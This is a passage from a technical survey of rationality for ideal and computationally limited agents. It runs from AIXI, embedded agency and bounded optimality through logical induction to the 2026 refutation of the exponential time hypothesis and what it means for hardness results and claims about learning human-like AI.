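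AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought. Laurent Orseau showed that it therefore fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration. Its average shortfall from the best value still available approaches zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable version of BayesExp.

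However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions it considers likely to be disastrous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because the best value it can still achieve there is low. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion for a general agent would be.

### Agents inside their environment

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange only actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who never supposes that the game is simulating the player. A real robot's computer, however, is part of the world and can break. AIXI can predict that a fall will lower its rewards, but not that the fall will change how it chooses actions. Hutter noted that a robot may work perfectly until its battery runs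 out, and by then it is too late to learn about charging, so it needs some built-in skills.

AIXI's prior cannot represent other agents like itself either because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among the environments the first considers. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. Each player should assign some probability to the others' actual strategies, but the best response to such beliefs is often too complex to belong to the set of strategies the players consider.

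*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this problem with reflective oracles. Such an oracle answers queries about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves use the oracle. A program could query whether it will output 1 with probability above ½ and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. Programs with access to this oracle can compute a set of environments that includes ones containing the ideal agents for that set.

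Bayesian agents of this kind may still play badly in an unknown environment, but they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling. An agent using this method repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that ordinary Bayesian players also approach such an equilibrium in known repeated games, and that limit-computable strategies can do so even in unknown ones. Wyeth and Hutter regard the oracle approach as excellent, but its agents still have unlimited computation, so it is unclear how they would reason about improving their own programs.

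Wyeth and Hutter also analysed a simpler agent, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its actions come from a process more complex than any it considers, so they studied the worst possible sequence of actions. Even if every percept just copies the last action, some sequence of actions prevents the agent from reliably learning this. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic computable environment that never ends. Joint AIXI might never produce the bad sequence, so its behaviour in practice is still an open question.

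Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from the environment instead. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite group of cells can act as an agent, with separate cells for input, output and memory. They proved that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, so its environment is always larger than the agent itself.

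They give this agent the objective of "interactivity", which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. Under this objective, an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, whereas deep linear networks sustained more of it the larger they were. But they chose this objective themselves, and an agent with a simple task, such as delivering one parcel, may have no reason to keep learning once it knows the route.

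## Rationality for agents with limited computation

The definitions of AIXI and the other ideal agents described so far ignore how much computation the agents use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for rationality suited to agents with limited information and computing power. Since then, several theories have defined rationality to account for the computation an agent uses.

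### Satisficing

The "economic man" of traditional theory can compute which of all the actions open to him is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon doubted that real people or firms resemble economic man and proposed satisficing as an alternative. A satisficing agent sets an aspiration level, which is the least it will accept, then considers its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Like an intention, an aspiration level saves deliberation. For example, someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 and accept the first offer of at least that much.

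An aspiration level can even be optimal. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another offer costs the seller $1,250. If she holds an offer of $15,000, the next one will be higher half the time, and when it is, it will be higher by $2,500 on average. Waiting therefore gains her an average of 0.5 × $2,500 = $1,250, which equals its cost, so $15,000 is the optimal level. If waiting cost $200, the optimal level would be $18,000.

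But the seller can do this calculation only if she knows how offers are distributed, and an agent with limited information often doesn't. It can instead raise its aspirations when good options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically inferior when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when it does not.

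Satisficing can also lead to choices that look irrational. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind.

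Simon held that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so the booking is rational if satisficing was a sensible way to choose. Thorstad objects that this merges two judgements that can differ. When a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, so their answer is wrong even if relying on a quick method was reasonable. Thorstad proposes assessing actions and deliberation separately. Camara's theorem supports this separation, because in its setting a sensible and tractable procedure produces choices that violate the expected-utility axioms.

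### The value of a computation

A more flexible agent decides, as it goes along, whether further thought is worthwhile. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility after counting the cost of deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a rule for selecting individual computations. If *S* is the information the agent has now and *S′* is what it will have after a computation, the value of the computation is

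VOC = E[*V*(*S′*)] − *V*(*S*) − *c*,

where *V*(*S*) is the expected utility of the action that looks best given *S*, E is the expected value over the computation's possible results, and *c* is its cost. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies this formula inside a planner that predicts future states, where each computation is one more update of a prediction.

The courier robot plans to use the corridor instead of the lift because it believes with probability 0.9 that door 7 is open. It could find out whether the door is locked by searching its records for one more second. If the door is locked, the robot would take the lift for a utility of 60 instead of walking to the door and getting 30. Ignoring the delay, the search raises expected utility by 0.1 × 30 = 3. But if the robot could have taken four steps in that second, the delay lowers utility by 4, so the value of the computation is 3 − 4 = −1 and the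 robot should set off at once. If the robot believed with probability only 0.6 that the door was open, the search would gain 0.4 × 30 = 12 and be worth the delay.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes the whole problem as an MDP. Its states are the results obtained so far, each computation reduces utility by *c*, and stopping yields the expected utility of the action that currently looks best. The average number of computations an optimal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. A single run can still be arbitrarily long, because results can cancel out, as the conflicting reports about the tiger do.

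Solving this MDP takes a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald assumed that the agent would act after at most one more computation. This assumption often makes the agent stop computing too early. Suppose one route is worth 0.7 and a new route is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with every success rate equally likely. Each simulation of the new route reduces the robot's utility by 0.001. One simulated success raises the estimated success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so no single simulation can change the robot's choice and it stops immediately. Two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4. They occur with probability 1/3, so running up to two simulations improves the expected value of the chosen route by about 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017 and reduces utility by at most 0.002.

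Hay and colleagues proved that the rule may stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends a computation, the optimal policy also continues to compute. They also showed that the optimal policy for choices like this one runs a limited number of simulations, here at most 207.

The one-step rule can work well despite this flaw. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

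In other tasks the world changes while the agent thinks, so how much a delay hurts performance depends on the situation. A robot in an empty room can search at length for the best path, but one facing moving obstacles has to react quickly. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) therefore trains robots to adjust how long they compute from state to state, instead of applying a fixed penalty per second.

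### The regress problem

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. In Thorstad's example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement could first choose a method of deliberating, but she could also deliberate about how to choose that method, and so on. Some theorists have shown that such a hierarchy of decision problems converges to a limit, often only after uncountably many levels. But a person with limited time cannot work through infinitely many decision problems.

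Optimal metareasoning can be intractable even at the second level. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved this for three tasks:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Dividing a fixed amount of computing time among several problems | NP-complete |
| Deciding which of several actions to evaluate next | NP-hard |
| Choosing a limited number of tests to identify the state of the world | PSPACE-hard |

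In the first task, a newspaper has until 5 am to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much any amount of computation on each city would save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. A small change in the total time can change the whole allocation, just as a slightly larger capacity can change the best set of items in the knapsack problem. Giving each minute to the city where it gains most would work if each extra minute on a city always gained less than the one before, but algorithms often make no progress during an initial set-up phase.

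The second task is hard even if the agent can evaluate each action in a single step with two possible results. In one of their examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at different sites but has time for only two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since copper would be worth less than what it already has. If it finds none, it should test for copper. The number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of sites.

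Conitzer and Sandholm regard their results as evidence that the policy decision theory recommends is sometimes infeasible, not as an argument against metareasoning. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about MDPs. Optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than running the agent's planning algorithm, but the proof runs that algorithm to completion before deciding how long it should have run.

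In practice, the agent can stop the regress by following a rule that takes little computation, without deliberating about the rule. Lin's rule estimates how much one more step of planning would improve the policy, assuming the agent never plans again after that step, and repeats the estimate at every step. In simulations it did best on problems where metareasoning could help most. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained a rule for selecting computations that was nearly optimal on three kinds of problem. Their rule was also useful in a simulated emergency when they counted the time spent running it.

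Agents built on language models face the same problem. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) counts model calls by an agent's controller and its workers against one budget, so if 20 calls remain and a cycle uses 4 for control and 6 for work, 10 are left. Current models do not necessarily allocate such budgets well. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models divide a shared budget among several questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

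### Bounded optimality

Cheap rules solve the practical problem but leave open what makes one rule better than another. Russell and Subramanian answer this by evaluating whole programs. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected utility of program *l* running on machine *M* in a set of environments **E**. The program *l* is bounded-optimal if

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) ≥ *V*(*l′*, *M*, **E**) for every program *l′* that *M* can run.

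Any time the program spends on reasoning or metareasoning already affects its utility, so no further level of metareasoning is needed. A best program must also exist, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. By contrast, AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but takes far longer than that time limit to choose among them.

Their example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The arrival time is unpredictable, so the machine can run several neural networks in sequence and use the answer from the most accurate one that has finished when the next letter arrives. Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and is right 40 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive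 at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slow network alone sorts 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of letters correctly, and the fast one alone sorts 32 per cent. Running the fast network and then the slow one sorts 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 44 per cent correctly, because the machine can use the fast network's answer from 2 to 7 seconds and the slow network's answer after that.

In a simulation with forty networks to choose from, the optimal sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility than the best single network at around six letters a minute, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew when arrival times became more variable. If the time available is known in advance, a sequence has no advantage, and the best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time.

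Bounded optimality relieves the agent of an impossible computation, but the designer now has to find the best program, which may also be impossible. For the mail sorter, an algorithm can do this in time proportional to the networks' total running time, which can be exponential in the number of digits. John Binder showed in 1994 that if an algorithm learns about arrival times only by querying their probabilities, it needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold 2 to the power 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot identify the best one.

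They also define a weaker standard that ignores constant factors in speed, as complexity theory does. Let *W*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest utility that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

*W*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *W*(*l′*, *M*, *n*) for every program *l′* and every *n* > *n*₀,

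where *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast as *M*. In other words, the program needs at most a faster machine to match every rival's worst case. For ordinary problems, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, this standard coincides with the usual definition of an asymptotically optimal algorithm.

Under this standard, the designer can build one program for all deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and returns its best answer when time runs out. For any deadline *t*, one of these programs has a limit between *t* and 2*t*. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than 4*t*, so a machine four times as fast completes them by *t*. Russell and Subramanian proved that this program is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every distribution of deadlines, provided that it receives a signal when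 time is up. If the value of an answer instead falls steadily with time, no signal arrives, and the program must have an aspiration level, a quality of answer at which it stops.

The guarantee is useful only if *k* is small. It also assumes that the designer already has a good program for each fixed deadline, so it does not make finding those programs any easier.

### A price on information

Another approach measures the cost of a decision by how far the agent's choice probabilities depart from its default behaviour. Christopher Sims brought information costs of this kind into economics, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a version for decision-making in general in 2013. Let *q*(*a*) be the prior probability that the agent takes action *a* without thinking, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability after deliberation. The agent chooses *p* to maximise

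Σ *p*(*a*) *U*(*a*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the relative entropy, measures how much information it takes to turn *q* into *p*, and 1/β is the price of that information. The solution is

*p*(*a*) = *q*(*a*) exp(β*U*(*a*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With two actions worth 1 and 0 and an even prior, the agent chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 it follows its prior, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the better action. At β = 3, always choosing the better action would give a utility of 1 minus a penalty of 0.23, for a net value of 0.77. Choosing the worse action 5 per cent of the time gives a net value of 0.79, so the optimal agent makes some mistakes. The agent's habits, represented by the prior, also affect its choices.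 If the prior probability of the better action is only 0.1, the agent chooses it 69 per cent of the time at β = 3.

The model predicts that people make serious errors less often than minor ones, and it is easy to fit to data. But information is a poor measure of computation. Starting from an even prior, choosing between two chess moves takes at most one bit of information, whether the better move is obvious or would take years of search to find. The formula also takes the utility of every action as given, and this is often the hardest thing to compute.

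### Uncertainty about logical facts

An agent that has not finished a computation is uncertain about its result. But standard probability theory, like the logics of belief, assumes logical omniscience, so an agent that obeys it is certain of every digit of π. Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that, to comply fully with his own theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit must first compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds it, which turns uncertainty about mathematics into uncertainty about a person.

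Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a more general solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, the reasoner assigns every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Traders are polynomial-time programs that buy and sell shares at these prices, while a theorem prover gradually proves or disproves more sentences. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting only outcomes the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit it.

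Suppose the reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "this remote digit of π is a 7" at 0.3, although only one in ten turned out to be true. A trader could sell such shares and gain 0.2 on each, on average, without limit. The price must therefore approach 0.1, unless some polynomial-time method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that

- the price of every sentence converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability;
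- if a polynomial-time program generates a list of theorems, one per day, the reasoner's price for each day's theorem approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets its criterion, but the algorithm is too slow to use in practice. It examines the traders' potential losses under every assignment of truth values to the sentences they trade, and the number of assignments grows exponentially. No polynomial-time program can meet the criterion. If one did, a trader could run the same program to predict the price of a sentence that in effect states "my price today is below 0.5". The trader would buy when the price is below 0.5, since the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, gaining at least 0.5 each time. The criterion's guarantees also hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how accurate the prices are by a given day.

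Logical induction concerns beliefs, whereas *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) develops a criterion for choices. The agent faces a series of decisions and learns only the reward of the option it takes. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must test every hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and it must follow those whose predictions do not prove too high. One way to meet these requirements is to auction each decision among the hypotheses. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays the amount it predicted and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps overestimating eventually runs out of money.

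Such an agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits of π at its expected payoff. The theory also covers situations where others predict the agent, because a hypothesis only has to accurately predict the rewards of following it, not describe how the world works. As with logical induction, the agent may make any number of poor decisions before it learns.

### Games with costly computation

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass introduced machine games, in which each player chooses a program instead of an action. A player's payoff depends on the actions the programs take and on the resources they use. By Nash's theorem, every ordinary finite game has an equilibrium, but a machine game may not.

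Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show that a game may have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. In the ordinary game's equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that using a program that always makes the same move reduces a player's payoff by 1, and using one that randomises reduces it by 2. Against any opponent, some single move does at least as well as a random choice before these reductions, and better after them, so no player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them could gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. Nash's theorem does not apply because it assumes that randomising does not reduce a player's payoff.

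Computational limits can also produce better outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the number of rounds is known, players with unlimited computation defect in every round, because they would defect in the last round and so have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on. Russell and Subramanian describe Abraham Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

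### Resource-rational analysis of human choice

In resource-rational analysis, cognitive scientists apply bounded optimality to the human brain. They specify a problem people face, the mental operations available, and the limits of those operations and the time and effort they take. They then derive the best strategy under these constraints and compare it with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise their assumptions and repeat the analysis.

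Anchoring is a standard example of behavior that looks like a bias if the effort of computation is ignored. People who estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial guess tend to stop too close to that guess. Suppose a guess is off by 40, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of an adjustment is as bad as an error of 3. The first three adjustments reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5, but a fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so the best strategy is to stop after three, with an error of 5 in the direction of the initial guess.

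Critics object that a researcher who can freely choose the penalties for computation can make almost any behaviour optimal. This resembles the triviality objection to expected utility, with hidden penalties in place of artificial outcomes. The objection has force whenever researchers fit the penalties to the same choices that the penalties are supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the penalties separately, for example from response times, and then predicting behaviour in a new task, but they rarely fix all their assumptions in advance.

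Some errors are also hard to explain as ways to save effort. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although people expect the larger one to be heavier. A reasoner who stopped too early would perceive something between the expectation and the evidence, but people err in the direction opposite to their expectation.

Other researchers deny that people use simple rules mainly to save effort. With small samples, counting the factors for and against an outcome can predict new cases better than a regression with fitted weights, because the fitted weights partly reflect chance. The psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they fought from how often they had sex, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. All twelve unhappy couples fought more than they had sex, compared with two of the thirty happy ones. Where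 simple rules are more accurate, even an agent with unlimited computation would have reason to use them.

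## What a proof of intractability shows about real agents

Theories of limited computation assume that real agents cannot do everything ideal agents do. Proofs of intractability seem to support this with a short argument:

1. A formal problem describes what the agent is supposed to do, such as finding the best plan.
2. The problem is intractable.
3. No physical agent can solve an intractable problem.
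4. Therefore no real agent does what the model describes.

The third step holds whatever the agent is made of. For example, a trillion processors running a 2ⁿ search in parallel can handle only about 40 more variables than one processor could in the same time. But the step holds only for an agent that must answer every input of every length exactly, and few agents have such a task.

### Worst cases and typical cases

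3-SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. In these formulas, setting one variable often forces the values of many others, and the solver records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. The same programs can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables. The hardest random formulas tend to have about 4.26 conditions per variable, the ratio at which they change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

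A worst-case proof shows that no fast program succeeds on every input. It does not show how often a given program will fail, which depends on the inputs the agent meets. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself show that any problem in NP is hard on typical inputs. The worst case matters most when an opponent chooses the inputs or when a single failure would be a disaster.

### Small parameters and actual sizes

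Parameterised analysis describes how running time depends on some feature of the input as well as on its length. In Cluster Editing, the input is a social network and a number *k*, and the task is to decide whether adding or removing at most *k* links can divide the network into separate groups in which everyone knows everyone else. The problem is NP-hard, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) cites an algorithm that takes on the order of 1.62ᵏ steps plus a polynomial in the size of the network. At *k* = 20, 1.62ᵏ is only about 15,500, however large the network is. Trying every set of 20 changes among 1,000 people would take more than 10⁹⁵ steps.

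A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some program solves it in *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *k* measures some other feature of it, *f* is any computable function, and *c* does not depend on *k*. Finding *k* mutual friends among *n* people seems to lack such a program. The obvious search takes about *n*ᵏ steps, which is 10³⁰ when *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, whereas a program that took 2ᵏ × *n*² steps would need about a billion. Inference in Bayesian networks is hard in general but fixed-parameter tractable with treewidth as the parameter. To apply an intractability result to a real agent, one therefore has to know which feature of the input makes the problem hard and whether that feature is large in the agent's environment.

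Growth rates also don't determine how many steps an algorithm takes at any particular input length. At *n* = 100,000, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000, while a polynomial one that takes *n*¹⁰ steps needs 10⁵⁰. Similarly, the proof that chess is EXPTIME-complete concerns the game generalized to boards of every size and does not show that chess on the ordinary board is hard.

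### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists can use the argument in reverse. People recognise objects, understand sentences and make plans in a reasonable time, so a model of one of these abilities must be wrong, at least as a general account, if it requires people to solve an intractable problem. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij calls the underlying principle the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that human cognitive abilities are limited to what people can compute with realistic amounts of time and memory. Her 2008 version also allows fixed-parameter tractable problems, if the parameters are small in the situations people face.

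*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) recommends using this constraint to improve theories. When a theory requires an intractable computation, researchers should look for the smallest revision that makes the theory tractable and keeps its motivation. For example, a theory that people compute exact probabilities in any Bayesian network might be revised to limit this ability to networks of small treewidth. The revised theory would predict that people make more mistakes when many causes interact, which experiments can test. The constraint is useful because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions, so data alone cannot settle which function people compute.

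A common reply is that people only behave as if they performed the calculations in a rational model. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine this reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*. The reply does not help if people's behaviour matches the model on every input, because whatever happens in their heads then computes the model's function, and the proof of intractability covers every method of computing it.

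Another reply is that people approximate the model. Van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham argued in 2011 that this does not answer the objection to intractable Bayesian models, because finding an approximate answer is a different computational problem, which must itself be tractable. Some approximation problems are tractable. A program can fill a knapsack to within 1 per cent of the greatest possible value in polynomial time. But estimating a probability in a Bayesian network to within 0.49 is NP-hard, so someone who claims that people approximate such probabilities must specify the kind of error or the kind of network.

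Critics can fairly object to rejecting a model outright because of worst-case analysis, since the hard inputs may never occur in daily life. But if they never do, the model is incomplete until its author describes the inputs that do occur, and the thesis gives researchers a reason to identify those inputs.

### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant *c* > 0, every program for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on some formulas with *n* variables. The constant could be tiny, but even if *c* were 0.01, the running time would double with every 100 additional variables. A stronger version, SETH, states that for *k*-SAT, in which each condition has up to *k* terms, the advantage over trying all 2ⁿ assignments disappears as *k* grows.

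In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated proof that both hypotheses are false. For any fixed *k*, OpenAI's algorithm solves *k*-SAT with *n* variables and *m* conditions in

(*n* + *m*)^(O(1)) × 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, where O hides constant factors. It also counts the satisfying assignments. The exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every *c* > 0, which refutes ETH, but it still grows faster than *n*^0.99. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an elementary proof in 18 pages.

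Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with the formula "(*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*)", which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Each condition in parentheses scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each assignment and adding up the products gives 5. Because both conditions contain *y*, a program can't count the solutions of each separately and multiply the results, as it could if they had no variable in common.

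The algorithm therefore replaces *y* in the second condition with a blend, (1 − T)*y* + T*z*, which makes the total 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition contains only *z*, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so the total at T = 0, which is the original count, is 3 + 2 = 5. In larger formulas the total is a polynomial of higher degree, so the algorithm needs its value and its rates of change at several settings of T. OpenAI's construction balances this extra work against the size of the separate parts, which each contain a shrinking fraction of the variables.

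### An algorithm too large to use

No real agent can benefit from this algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Anthropic's algorithm is also useful only for enormous formulas. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved several steps and estimates that the algorithm's proved bound still beats the best known methods for general 3-SAT only above about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. He also found that no algorithm in a broad class that includes this one can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however much researchers improve its constants.

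An exponential algorithm published by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer in 1985 saves a great deal of time on small formulas. According to Cook, it takes about 1.618ⁿ steps times the length of the formula, where n is the number of variables. Before multiplying by the formula's length, 60 variables take about an hour at a billion steps a second, compared with 36 years for 2ⁿ steps.

### Which hardness results survive

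After the refutation, proofs that assumed ETH or SETH no longer establish their lower bounds, including those for planning in observable POMDPs. A bound can still be true when its proof no longer holds up, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity.

| Result | What it relies on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* > 0 | ETH | False |
| Cluster Editing has no algorithm subexponential in *k* | ETH | False |
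| Finding *k* mutual friends takes *n* to a power proportional to *k* | ETH | Unproved |
| Checking whether two of *n* lists of zeros and ones never have a 1 in the same place takes nearly *n*² steps | SETH | Unproved |
| Deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete | A proof without assumptions | Stands |
| Optimal planning for teams has no polynomial-time algorithm | The proof that P ≠ NEXPTIME | Stands |
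| Planning to reach a goal in a POMDP without a time limit is undecidable | A proof without assumptions | Stands |

Completeness results still hold because they only compare problems with one another. 3-SAT remains NP-complete, and the new algorithm is far too slow to show that P = NP.

The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that it gives subexponential algorithms for problems that translate into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. One is Independent Set, the problem of finding many people in a network who are all strangers to each other. If the chosen people must instead form a connected group, the natural translation needs on the order of *n* log *n* variables, which is too many for the new bound to help. Fortnow's example is the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithm still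 takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so the new result doesn't help a courier plan a round through *n* rooms.

Many of the lost bounds have slightly weaker replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no program solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this claim, because they do not shrink the exponent by a fixed power of *n*.

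Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size *s* into a planar map with about *s*² towns, so that a round trip through every town exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Under ETH, finding such a trip among *n* towns takes time exponential in √*n*. Under the older hypothesis, no program can find one in 2^(*n*^(0.5−ε)) steps, a bound that is nearly as strong.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to imply some of the finer bounds that ETH implied. For example, suppose one must pick a person from each of *k* rows of *k* people so that all those picked know one another. Trying every choice takes *k*ᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could do much better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) reports that Szeider proposes keeping this bound as a separate hypothesis.

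Lower bounds that need no hypothesis would be safer, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that researchers can so far prove strong ones only for restricted models of computation.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues applied the argument from intractability to AI. They claimed to prove that no practical method can learn human-like or human-level intelligence from data. They concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human but cannot even approximately match human behaviour.

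They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. Her data are pairs of a situation *s* and a human behaviour *b*, drawn from a distribution D. Each situation is a string of *n* bits, and B is the set of possible behaviours. In situation *s*, the human-like behaviours form a smaller set Bₛ. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits such that

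Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The first term on the right is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The engineer's method need only find such a program with some small probability, which may also shrink within the same limit. If one in four behaviours is human-like, *n* = 100 and the margin is 1/*n*, her program must behave like a human 26 per cent of the time.

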